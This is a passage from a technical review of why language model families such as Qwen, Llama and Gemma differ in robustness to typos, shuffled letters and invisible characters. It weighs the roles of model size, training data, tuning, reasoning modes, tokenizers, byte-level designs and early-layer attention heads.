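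*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on edited French text. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell most when it had to pick a sensible continuation of a text, and Gemma-3-12B's fell most on natural language inference. Keyboard typos, the most harmful edit at the higher of two intensities, lowered the models' scores by only 0.9 to 4.0 points, so differences between the two families on such input must be smaller still. A large gap like Qwen's lead on invisible characters may only appear when the corruption is extreme.

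### Size

Within a family, larger models are usually more robust to ordinary typos. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports that larger models lost less accuracy in both families it covers, although the probabilities they gave to their answers did not show the same improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy loss shrinks steadily with size for Gemma and OLMo.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also found an advantage for larger models. The experiment added typos to between 1 and 16 tokens of questions that each model had first answered correctly. The larger models kept more of their accuracy, even though their questions were probably harder, since they can answer more hard questions.

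Qwen3 doesn't fit this pattern. Its medium model lost a larger share of its score to typos than either its small or its large one. Zhuo and colleagues write that larger models in a family are consistently more robust, but their scores for one invisible character don't support this. Qwen3-4B solved 15.1% of the problems, Qwen3-8B 18.8% and Qwen3-14B only 11.7%, while Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% and Qwen3-235B 66.3%.

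Qwen3-14B did barely better than Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 10.0%. A researcher who had picked the 14B model to represent Qwen would have found almost no difference between the families.

The jump after 14B coincides with a change of architecture. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and pass each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. If experts help at all, they don't help with corruption in general, because Qwen3-32B, which has no experts, beats Qwen3-30B by 14 points on typos and by 24 on shuffled letters.

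Size can't explain why Qwen3-30B beats Llama-3.1-70B on invisible characters, because the larger model does worse. If size helps, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters would probably trail Qwen3-30B by at least as much. But size could explain some or all of Llama's lead on typos.

Very large models remain vulnerable too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that corrupting the individual letters (jamo) in Korean syllable blocks did more damage than deleting spaces, both in Qwen3-235B and in Google's 2026 model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The paper concludes that the weakness does not depend on scale or training regime. Results from two models can show that neither scale nor one developer's training has removed the weakness, but they don't rule out that different training data would.

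### Training data

A model that has seen many misspelled words in training has had more practice at reading them. This explanation goes back at least to 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of its contemporaries on scrambled text. Even when all the letters in each word were scrambled at random, its reconstructions removed 95% of the edit distance to the original sentences, while most other models struggled. OpenAI hadn't disclosed even the model's size, so *Unnatural Error Correction* could offer only guesses, including that GPT-4 had trained on a huge amount of text with errors in it and that its training had included restoring damaged text as a task. GPT-4 no longer leads, but developers still disclose so little about their data that the same guesses are hard to check for current families.

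Some of the best evidence for the role of data comes from comparing languages within one family. Typos at a rate of 10% lowered Gemma's score by 11.9% in Russian but did not lower it in English, even though the models and their attention design were the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a familiar script. Russian, which has plenty of data but uses another script, is a partial exception. The tokenizer could also contribute, since it may split Russian words into more pieces than English ones. The average for each language also covers a somewhat different set of tasks.

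Gemma's scores vary more between languages than the scores of the three families' large models vary from each other, so differences of this size can arise without any difference in architecture.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested models in six languages using typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Google's mT5 models were the most robust, and the paper suggests this is probably because of their massive training data. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because mT5 also differs from the other models in architecture.

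Zhao and colleagues suggest that exposure in training also explains why realistic typos do less damage than unrealistic ones. If so, real typos should do the least damage. But when the researchers tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters on misspellings from Wikipedia edits, it solved only 16.4% of the maths problems at a typo rate of 70%, compared with 12.0% with unrealistic typos and 38.8% with simulated realistic ones.

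This is evidence against exposure explaining the difference, but it isn't decisive. The Wikipedia collection also contains edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which could make a maths problem unsolvable. On reading comprehension, scores for the three kinds of typo ranged from 52.7% to 61.9%, a much smaller spread.

The obvious experiment is to train the same model several times with different amounts of misspelled text, then test each version on typos. The closest studies each lack one part of this. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) varies the noise in the training text of a model with 160 million parameters, and repeats the test on a model with 1 billion. But "robustness" in its title means learning well despite noisy data. It mainly measures how well the trained model predicts clean text, which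 doesn't show how well the model reads misspelled text.

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) compares three small BERT models trained on normal Wikipedia text, on text with the inner letters of each word sorted, and on text with all the letters of each word sorted. BERT is an older kind of model that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token, so the results may not carry over to Llama or Qwen. The paper also cites work from 2018 in which training on noisy data reduced the damage that noise did to earlier neural models. Training data therefore likely affects robustness in today's families too, but the 2018 work doesn't show by how much.

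Two Qwen models from successive generations suggest that training could have a large effect on robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 points, that of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.9 and that of Qwen2-7B by 11.7. The two Qwen models have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their training, yet the gap between their losses is larger than the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2-7B was also the most accurate of all the models on clean requests, so its sensitivity to typos isn't a sign of general weakness.

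These figures come from 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so each could easily be off by a couple of points. That makes the comparison between Qwen2.5 and Llama uncertain, but the 10-point difference between the two Qwen models is harder to attribute to chance. The effect of the random choice of typos depends on the size of the test. When the Korean study regenerated its whole benchmark with two other random seeds, average scores changed by at most 0.07 points.

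### Tuning and thinking

Many developers now train models to reason at length as well as to follow instructions. This post-training does not change the architecture, so architecture cannot explain any resulting change in robustness.

Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to improve robustness much. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, tuned models scored higher than their base versions both with and without typos, but typos often lowered their scores by at least as many points as they lowered the base versions' scores. The distinction between base and tuned models matters when reading other studies, which don't always compare the same kind of checkpoint. In Zhuo and colleagues' list of models, the links for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-32B lead to base versions, while the Llama 3.1 models are tuned.

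More drastic post-training may have a much larger effect. The survey of 41 models includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from its own reasoning model. Typos lowered this model's accuracy by 25.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The two share most of their architecture, so the difference must come largely from training or from how the test handles a reasoning model's answers. A program designed to read short labels could easily misread a long chain of reasoning.

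Thinking mode allows a cleaner comparison, because both modes use the same weights. With one invisible character inserted after each visible one, thinking raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on maths from 43.4% to 57.5%. The relative benefit was larger for longer text. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem and corrupted the whole text. With the longest story, Qwen3-30B solved 22.3% of the problems with thinking and 5.2% without.

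On 100 programming problems, the picture is mixed. With one invisible character after each visible one, thinking raised every model's score, but it didn't always preserve more of the clean score:

| Model | Clean score | One invisible character | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 | 6.8 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 53.2 | 17.2 | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.9 | 18.9 | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 55.7 | 23.0 | 59% |
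| DeepSeek-Chat | 51.5 | 49.0 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 60.8 | 52.6 | 14% |

So thinking can make a model better at a task without making it more robust in the relative sense.

Thinking seems to have made a newer model less robust to typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its standard and thinking modes, which were almost equally accurate on clean text. Keyboard typos at a rate of 10% lowered accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems compared. In standard mode, accuracy fell from 88% to 77% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physics. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos instead of compensating for it.

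That conclusion may be too general. The test used 100 questions, so the drop on any one task could be off by several points. It also differs from Zhuo and colleagues' experiment in both the tasks and the corruption. A maths problem takes several steps to solve anyway, and a long answer leaves room to work out the original wording along the way. Reasoning may help less on a short factual question and create more chances to misread it.

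*SyntaxBench* (2026) supports the view that the effect of thinking depends on the task and the model. It tests how well models manipulate characters in clean text, for example by finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.82 with it, while thinking made little difference for Gemma 4 31B in at least some settings. A model might use these character skills to repair a misspelled word, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it does.

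The results on 2026 models are of limited use for explaining differences between families. *SyntaxBench* compares two open families but doesn't corrupt the input. The studies that do corrupt it use GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and OpenAI and Google don't publish enough about these models' architecture to connect their scores to a component.

### Rewriting the problem before solving it

Two models with equal reading ability could still get different scores if one writes out a clean version of the problem first, as Qwen3-30B does far more often than Llama-3.1-70B. Zhuo and colleagues took problems with one invisible character after each visible one and sorted the responses by whether they included a correct clean version, a flawed one or none.

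They then changed the prompt. In one version, they told the model that the text contained meaningless characters and asked it to remove them before answering. In another, they included a worked example of removing them. The figures for Qwen are again with thinking off.

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: attempts to rewrite | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B: attempts to rewrite | Llama-3.1-70B: accuracy |
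|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.3% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| With instruction | 99.4% | 66.0% | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| With one example | 99.9% | 78.8% | 100% | 50.8% |

A single example made Llama rewrite every problem and raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. This 41-point gain, with the same weights, tokenizer and attention design, is larger than the 33-point lead Qwen had when neither model had the example. Llama's original score of 10% is therefore a poor measure of what its architecture can do with such text.

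The example helped Qwen more than thinking did. Qwen3-30B scored 78.8% with the example and thinking off, compared with 72.8% with the instruction and thinking on. The paper's text attributes the 78.8% to thinking mode, but its results table lists it under non-thinking. Qwen attempted a rewrite in 65.2% of responses with thinking on, about as often as with thinking off, so the gain from thinking didn't come from more frequent rewriting.

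By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the loss from typos stayed about the same whether they gave models zero, one, three or five worked examples. But their examples paired a misspelled question with its correct answer, whereas Zhuo and colleagues' example showed the model how to recover the text. Examples may help with corrupted text only if they show how to deal with it.

Llama and Qwen seem to differ in more than strategy. The example helped Qwen too, so the gap between them shrank only from 33 to 28 points. With the instruction alone, the gap grew to 50 points because Qwen almost always followed the instruction and Llama mostly didn't, a difference that probably comes from post-training. Llama also solved only 10% of the problems it didn't rewrite, while Qwen solved 33% of the ones it didn't rewrite, although Qwen's may have been easier.

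The results with one example show where most of the remaining gap arises. Let *r* be the share of responses with a correct rewrite, *a* the accuracy after a correct rewrite and *b* the accuracy in all other cases. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

For Llama, *r* is 51%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 22%. For Qwen, they are 87.5%, 85% and 39%. The two models solve a correctly rewritten problem almost equally well, but Qwen produces a correct rewrite far more often. If Llama had Qwen's *r* and kept its own *a* and *b*, its accuracy would be about 73%, which would close about three quarters of the remaining gap.

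This calculation depends on Qwen3-30B's own labels, and the model seems to be a lenient judge. When Zhuo and colleagues put typos into every word, it classed 16.2% of its responses as containing a correct rewrite, but only 3.3% of those responses reached the right answer. Since Qwen solves 94% of clean problems, most of those rewrites must have contained errors. If the judge was more lenient towards one model than the other, the values of *r* would be wrong. The Chinese instructions could also have affected how Qwen restated English problems.

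Rewriting does not guarantee success either. When every word was shuffled, Qwen3-30B attempted a rewrite in 99.7% of its responses, but more than half of the rewrites were flawed, and it scored only 38.5%.

An architectural explanation therefore needs to account for only part of the 33-point gap, mainly why Llama makes more mistakes than Qwen when both attempt to recover the same text. Differences in attention could be the cause, but so could differences in training or in how each model's tokenizer splits the corrupted text.

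## How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer

A tokenizer could make one model misread corrupted text more often than another, because it determines which pieces of a damaged word the model receives. Researchers can test this explanation more directly than most, because they can split the same text into tokens differently or train models that differ only in their tokenizer.

### How one letter changes the tokens

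Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes step by step. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes and finds the most frequent adjacent pair. It merges this pair into a new token, adds the token to the vocabulary, and repeats the search until the vocabulary is full. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gets the same tokens.

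Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned six merges, in this order: o + r, l + d, w + or, wor + ld, r + o, and ro + d. The table shows how it would tokenize the word "world". A dot stands for an invisible character.

| Version | Text | Tokens | What happened to the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | world | world | nothing |
| Typo | worlf | wor + l + f | one is wrong |
| Shuffled | rodlw | rod + l + w | all present, in the wrong order |
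| Invisible characters | w·o·r·l·d· | w + · + o + · + r + · + l + · + d + · | all present, with noise in between |
| Forced cut in the middle | world | wor + ld | nothing |
| Forced character by character | world | w + o + r + l + d | nothing |

Changing the last letter of "world" prevents two merges, because the tokenizer can't form "ld" without the "d" and can't complete "world" without "ld". The shuffled version contains "rod", a familiar token with an unrelated meaning.

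The model learned its vector for "world" from every appearance of that token in the training data. When a typo turns the word into "worlf", the model instead looks up the vectors for "wor", "l" and "f", which rarely appeared together there.

Tokenizers differ in how they split the same typo. *TokSuite* shows that the tokenizers of Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and GPT-4o all encode "doctor" as a single token. When the word is misspelled as "doctro", the Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro", while the other two split it into "doct" and "ro".

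The number of tokens in a misspelled word is a poor predictor of how much the misspelling hurts accuracy. Six of the 14 models in *TokSuite* got the question "The number of days in a week is" wrong when "week" was replaced with "weak", although both words are single tokens. In Turkish, a misspelling can improve the split. Gemma-2's tokenizer splits "saatteki" ("in the hour") into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat" ("hour"), "de" and "ki".

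A typo usually both changes the tokens and removes information. To separate these effects, researchers leave the text intact and change only where it is split into tokens, as in the last two rows of the table.

### Intact text in unfamiliar pieces

Zhuo and colleagues varied how their grade-school maths problems were tokenized. In one test, they gave the models clean problems with every character as a separate token. In another, they cut each word at a random point and tokenized the two halves separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e". They report results from the random cuts for only two models.

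| Model | Normal tokens | Random cut in each word | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | – | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | – | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | – | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | – | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | – | 24.0% |

Random cuts lowered the two models' scores by less than a point. Zhuo and colleagues describe them as the more complex challenge, because the model has to work out which letters each wrong token contains and then reassemble the word. But they did less harm than single-character tokens did, probably because one cut leaves most of a word in familiar pieces.

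Reading single characters is much harder for small models. Qwen3-0.6B lost more than half its score. Llama-3.1-8B lost 13 points, twice as many as Qwen3-8B did. Small differences in these scores may not mean much, because Qwen3-1.7B has a clean score of 85.3% in this experiment and 77.4% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Zheng and colleagues ran a broader test with 20 benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models. They split text either into single characters or at random, choosing from all the ways of splitting it more finely than the tokenizer does. The random splits break words up more than a single cut per word does. The next table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

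| Model | Random cuts | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models generally did worse the more tokens the text was cut into. They kept more of their score when they could write a free-form answer than when they had to pick an option directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their answers in normal tokens, which they can read back. If so, rewriting a corrupted problem may help for the same reason.

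The model families therefore differ in how well they read unfamiliar tokens, even when the text has no typos. But this ability doesn't translate simply into robustness to typos. OLMo-2-7B lost 38% of its score when correctly spelled text was split into single characters. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with typos in 10% of words, the OLMo model of that size lost only 7.9%, about the same as Qwen3-4B. Light typos leave most words whole, so a model can be bad at reading fragments and still do fairly well.

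The results for different languages also suggest that fragmentation is only part of the problem. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that Qwen's tokenizer already splits Bengali and eight other languages almost into single characters. Typos can't fragment Bengali text much further, yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests they hurt Qwen most in Bengali. Having so few whole words may make Bengali harder for Qwen to process, but the extra fragments from typos probably didn't cause the drop in performance.

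### How much of the gap between Qwen and Llama remains

Inserting one invisible character after each visible one widened Qwen3-30B's lead over Llama-3.1-70B by 32.9 points. Splitting the text into single-character tokens, without the invisible characters, widened the lead by only 2.6 points, from 0.5 to 3.1. On this estimate, token fragmentation accounts for about 8% of the 32.9-point increase.

By the same calculation, the tokenizer accounts for about 11% of the effect of shuffled letters on Qwen3-32B's lead over Llama. Shuffling widened that lead by 24.2 points, and single-character tokens widened it by 2.7. Roughly nine tenths of this effect and the previous one remain unexplained.

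This calculation assumes that the harms from fragmentation and noise add up, but they may not. Splitting text into single letters could do little harm on its own and still make it much harder for the model to ignore noise between the letters.

A comparison within the Qwen family suggests that something other than the tokenizer matters more. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B read single characters about equally well (91.5% and 91.4%), but Qwen3-14B did far worse when each visible character was followed by an invisible one (11.7% against 43.4%).

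The variety of the inserted characters also has a large effect. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same, but 2.2% when Zhuo and colleagues drew them from 256 different characters. They don't say how many they inserted each time, but 2.2% fits their results for three. The letters were equally separated in both cases, so the difference must come from the inserted characters themselves. Tokenizers might still contribute, since they could use different numbers of tokens for the same invisible character.

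The way the tokenizers handle numbers may also contribute to Llama's lower robustness. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, while Qwen's makes each digit a separate token. Invisible characters inserted between digits therefore break up Llama's groups but leave Qwen's digit tokens intact.

How a tokenizer splits numbers can greatly affect accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead of the left, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. But single-character tokens also split numbers, and they lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score on the maths problems by only 5.3 points. So separated digits alone can't explain much of that model's 84-point fall.

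The tokenizer does much more harm when it combines real letters and noise in the same token, which is why inserting one visible "A" after every character did more damage than inserting two. One insertion turns "world" into "wAoArAlAdA", which a tokenizer may split into pieces such as "Ar" and "Al". With two insertions, the tokenizer probably groups the As together and keeps more of the real letters separate from them.

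By contrast, the harmless random cuts produce only pieces with the right letters in the right order. A model apparently copes much better with unfamiliar cuts than with tokens that combine the wrong characters. Shuffled words also contain such tokens, like the "rod" in "rodlw", and different tokenizers will produce different ones. These differences could explain more of the gap on shuffled text than the 11% above, because tests on clean text can't detect them. Forcing single-character tokens on shuffled problems would measure the effect, but Zhuo and colleagues report that control only for the inserted "A".

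### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

*TokSuite* takes the most direct approach, comparing 14 models that have different tokenizers but the same Llama-3.2-1B architecture. Each has about a billion parameters outside the tables that link tokens to vectors. All trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. They also started from the same random values, so any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same vector in both models.

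The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Most are variants of 40 easy questions, such as how many legs a cow has. Native speakers translated these and then altered them in ways typical of their language. The test also has simple maths and science questions. The table shows what share of its clean accuracy each model lost. "Noise" includes typos, missing spaces and OCR errors, and the average also covers changes such as missing accents, informal number formatting and decorative fonts.

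| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Clean accuracy | Average loss | Loss from English noise | Loss from other noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 10% | 18% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 83% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 80% | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 84% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 83% | 24% | 18% | 22% |
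| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85% | 24% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 84% | 25% | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 86% | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 86% | 26% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 88% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 84% | 26% | 19% | 25% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% | 14% | 21% |

The tokenizers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma tie at 26%. When training and the rest of the architecture are the same, these three tokenizers seem to make models about equally robust overall. Tekken comes from Mistral AI, but its vocabulary is much larger than that of the Mistral-7B models, so we can infer little about those models from its result.

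Most of the ranking may be due to chance. When the researchers trained the Llama version from three different random starts, its average loss ranged from 24% to 27%. Excluding TokenMonster, the averages in the whole table range only from 22% to 27%.

The amount of training text matters little, but controlling for it also changes the tokenizers' ranking. Because the models trained on the same number of tokens, those with longer tokens saw more text. The model with Gemma-2's tokenizer saw 471 gigabytes, compared with 100 for ByT5's. The researchers retrained four models on identical text. The losses were 23% for Llama, 24% for Gemma and Comma, and 25% for Qwen, so Comma no longer led.

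XGLM ranks near the top because its tokenizer converts decorative characters to ordinary ones before splitting the text into tokens. It lost 11% on these characters, while the other models lost 51% to 61%. Without that category, XGLM and Llama have the same average loss, about 23%. This normalisation is a real advantage of the tokenizer, but it wouldn't help with a shuffled word.

TokenMonster is the only clear outlier. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, whereas TokenMonster is designed to split a word the same way wherever it appears. *TokSuite* suggests that this consistency may explain its robustness. But the TokenMonster model also has the lowest clean accuracy. Losing 17% of its 76% leaves it at about 63%, while losing 26% of 87% leaves Llama at about 64%. The comparison is rough because the averages weight the questions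 differently, but it suggests that the TokenMonster model is no more accurate on altered text.

The paper concludes that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than a model's size or training, but its results on noise don't fit this conclusion well. Models with the Llama tokenizer lost 20% from English noise at 300 million parameters, 15% at 1 billion and 9% at 7 billion. The 11-point difference between the smallest and largest of these models is larger than the 9-point difference between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers.

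Among released models, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 11% on the same test, Gemma-2-9B 13% and Llama-3.1-8B 19%. Their tokenizers tied in the controlled comparison, so most of this gap probably comes from something other than the tokenizer, unless tokenizers matter more after longer training.

The Qwen and Llama tokenizers still differ on some individual tests. With invisible zero-width characters in Farsi text, the Qwen version lost 38% and the Llama version lost 30%. In Chinese, the losses were 11% and 3%. The Qwen version did worse in both languages, yet Qwen3-30B has a large lead over Llama-3.1-70B on invisible characters, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the source of that lead.

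On English typos, the Qwen version lost 23% and the Llama version 8%, which matches Llama-3.1-70B's lead over Qwen3-30B on misspelled maths problems. The tokenizer might contribute to that lead. But these tests probably used a few dozen questions each, and Qwen3-32B does as well as Llama on the misspelled problems.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Some researchers replace the subword tokenizer with a model that reads smaller units. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) splits text only at spaces. A small encoder reads the characters of each word and turns them into one vector. A larger model, the backbone, processes these word vectors, and a small decoder spells out the next word.

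In this design, "world", "worlf" and "rodlw" each take up one position in the backbone. The encoder receives every letter and can learn to give similar words similar vectors. A missing space is still a problem because it joins two words into one.

Neitemeier and colleagues report that their models are significantly more robust to perturbations than models with a 64,000-token vocabulary, and about as good at ordinary tasks. Both kinds of model saw the same text and used the same amount of computation. But equal computation doesn't mean equal size. The paper estimates the costs of the two designs as

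$$C_{\text{tokens}} = S_T\,(P_{\text{backbone}} + P_{\text{head}}), \qquad C_{\text{words}} = S_W\,P'_{\text{backbone}} + 2\,(S + S_W)\,P_{\text{char}}$$

where *S* is the number of characters in a text, *S*<sub>T</sub> the number of tokens and *S*<sub>W</sub> the number of words. Each *P* is a number of parameters, with "head" covering the vocabulary tables and "char" the encoder or decoder. The training text has about 0.69 words per token. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the encoder and decoder together cost about as much as the head they replaced. For the totals to match, the new backbone must therefore be about 1/0.69, or 1.45, times as large. Some of the extra robustness could come from this larger backbone or from the encoder's extra attention layers.

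*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes BLT, a model that groups bytes into patches of varying length. BLT beat two Llama 3 models with ordinary tokenizers by more than 25 points on CUTE, a test of spelling and of changing the letters or words in a text. This shows that BLT has better access to letters, but CUTE doesn't measure how well a model answers questions that contain typos. BLT also changes how the model processes text after dividing it into patches, so the gain isn't due to the tokenizer alone. *TokSuite* left such models out of its controlled comparison for the same reason.

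*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents H-Net, a model that learns during training where to split text. The paper tested it on altered versions of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the best of four endings. All the paper's byte-level models were more robust than a Transformer with a tokenizer, given the same data and computation. The researchers added no noise to the training text, so deliberate training on corrupted text doesn't explain the advantage.

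The alterations still reduced H-Net's accuracy substantially. Its best version scored 31.1%, 34.7%, 44.1%, 33.0% and 61.7% on the five kinds of alteration, where guessing would score 25%. The comparison also involves more than a change of tokenizer, because H-Net processes text in stages and learns its own boundaries.

The ByT5 version in *TokSuite* is a cleaner test of reading bytes because it has no special encoder. It lost 14% from English noise, barely less than the Llama version's 15%, and 18% from noise in other languages, compared with 24% for the Llama version. Reading bytes may therefore help somewhat, but much of the advantage of models like H-Net could come from their other parts.

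Independent results for released byte-level models are also mixed. On the *TokSuite* test, the 1-billion-parameter BLT lost 21% on average, the same as Llama-3.2-1B. It lost slightly less than Llama on English noise (6% against 8%) and more on noise in other languages (23% against 18%). Bolmo-1B, another byte-level model, lost 23% on English noise, more than any of the 14 controlled models.

### Training models to read other segmentations

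A model can also learn to cope with unusual tokens while keeping its tokenizer. Zheng and colleagues found that models learn to answer such input sensibly mainly during instruction tuning. When given a request split into single characters, base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama wrote garbled text with words such as "haviin", while instruction-tuned versions answered much more normally.

The base models could still identify words split into unusual tokens. When asked to repeat such a word, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. But neither could reliably distinguish an unusually split word from a misspelled one. The base version was correct 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, while guessing would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues think the base model treats the text as full of spelling mistakes and continues in the same style. A tuned model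 has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama-3.2-1B in several ways. After normal tuning, 79% of the words it wrote in response to single-character requests were common English words. Without the special formatting that separates a request from its answer, the share fell to 7%. Someone who compares a base model from one family with a tuned model from another could therefore mistake an effect of tuning for an effect of the tokenizer.

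Developers can also vary how a word is split during training. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, so that "world" sometimes enters the model as "wor" and "ld". This is meant to make models more robust to rare and misspelled words. *TokSuite* suggests the method as a way to combine the efficiency of subwords with the robustness of bytes, but doesn't test it.

DeepSeek did something similar on a smaller scale when training DeepSeek-V3, randomly splitting some tokens that combine several punctuation marks. According to Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek didn't report what happens without this step. An updated version of the model solved 82.6% of Zhuo and colleagues' maths problems with every word shuffled, many more than Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did. But the shuffled words contained only letters, so training on split punctuation is unlikely to explain much of that lead.

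## How attention heads rebuild a corrupted word

When a tokenizer splits a misspelled word into pieces, the model has to recover the intended word. Models seem to do much of this in their first few layers. Suppose the tokenizer splits "world" into "wor" and "ld". Attention heads in an early layer carry information from "wor" to the position of "ld". They have to gather the pieces at the last position because positions in a decoder-only model can't attend to later ones. The feed-forward block there combines this information with the vector for "ld", so that the position represents the whole word. Later layers can then use that position much as if "world" had been a single token. Researchers call this detokenization.

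### Evidence from correctly spelled words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced these steps in Llama 2 7B, an older model with 32 layers. They took about 9,000 English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split each into two tokens. They measured how well the model had reassembled each word by the cosine similarity between its internal state at the second token and its state at the intact word, near the end of the network. This score, which they call canonicity, is 1 when the two states point in the same direction.

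The model recovers the original word much better from some splits than from others. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" scores 0.91, while "error" split into "err" and "or" scores 0.48. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words like "technology", as it would after the intact word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word for 78% of the splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

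Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching on pairs of words that share a piece. "Poor" ("po" + "or") and "error" ("err" + "or") have the same last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. They copied the output of one attention block from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and measured how far the final state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the attention block in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than any other block. A similar swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6%.

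Pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", gave the opposite result. Swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention delivers the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines the pieces.

Three heads in that layer produced most of attention's effect, together closing 39% of the gap. In these pairs, the heads' effect came almost entirely from the values they carried from the first piece. Copying the queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing.

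*From Tokens to Words* (2024) also reports that feed-forward blocks supply a word's representation before it appears at the word's last token, and describes these blocks as an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter doubt that the block works like a dictionary lookup, because weakening its output degrades the word gradually, with no threshold. But *From Tokens to Words* calls its lexicon "soft", meaning that it blends several vectors to form a word, so the two accounts may be similar.

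Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families, although the number of layers involved varied with position encoding. When they split words into up to six tokens, the middle tokens relayed information to the last one.

### Whether the model uses the rebuilt word

A model could rebuild a word internally without relying on it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, using correctly spelled questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the model's internal states with the vectors in its lookup table and took the five best matches at each position. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear among these matches.

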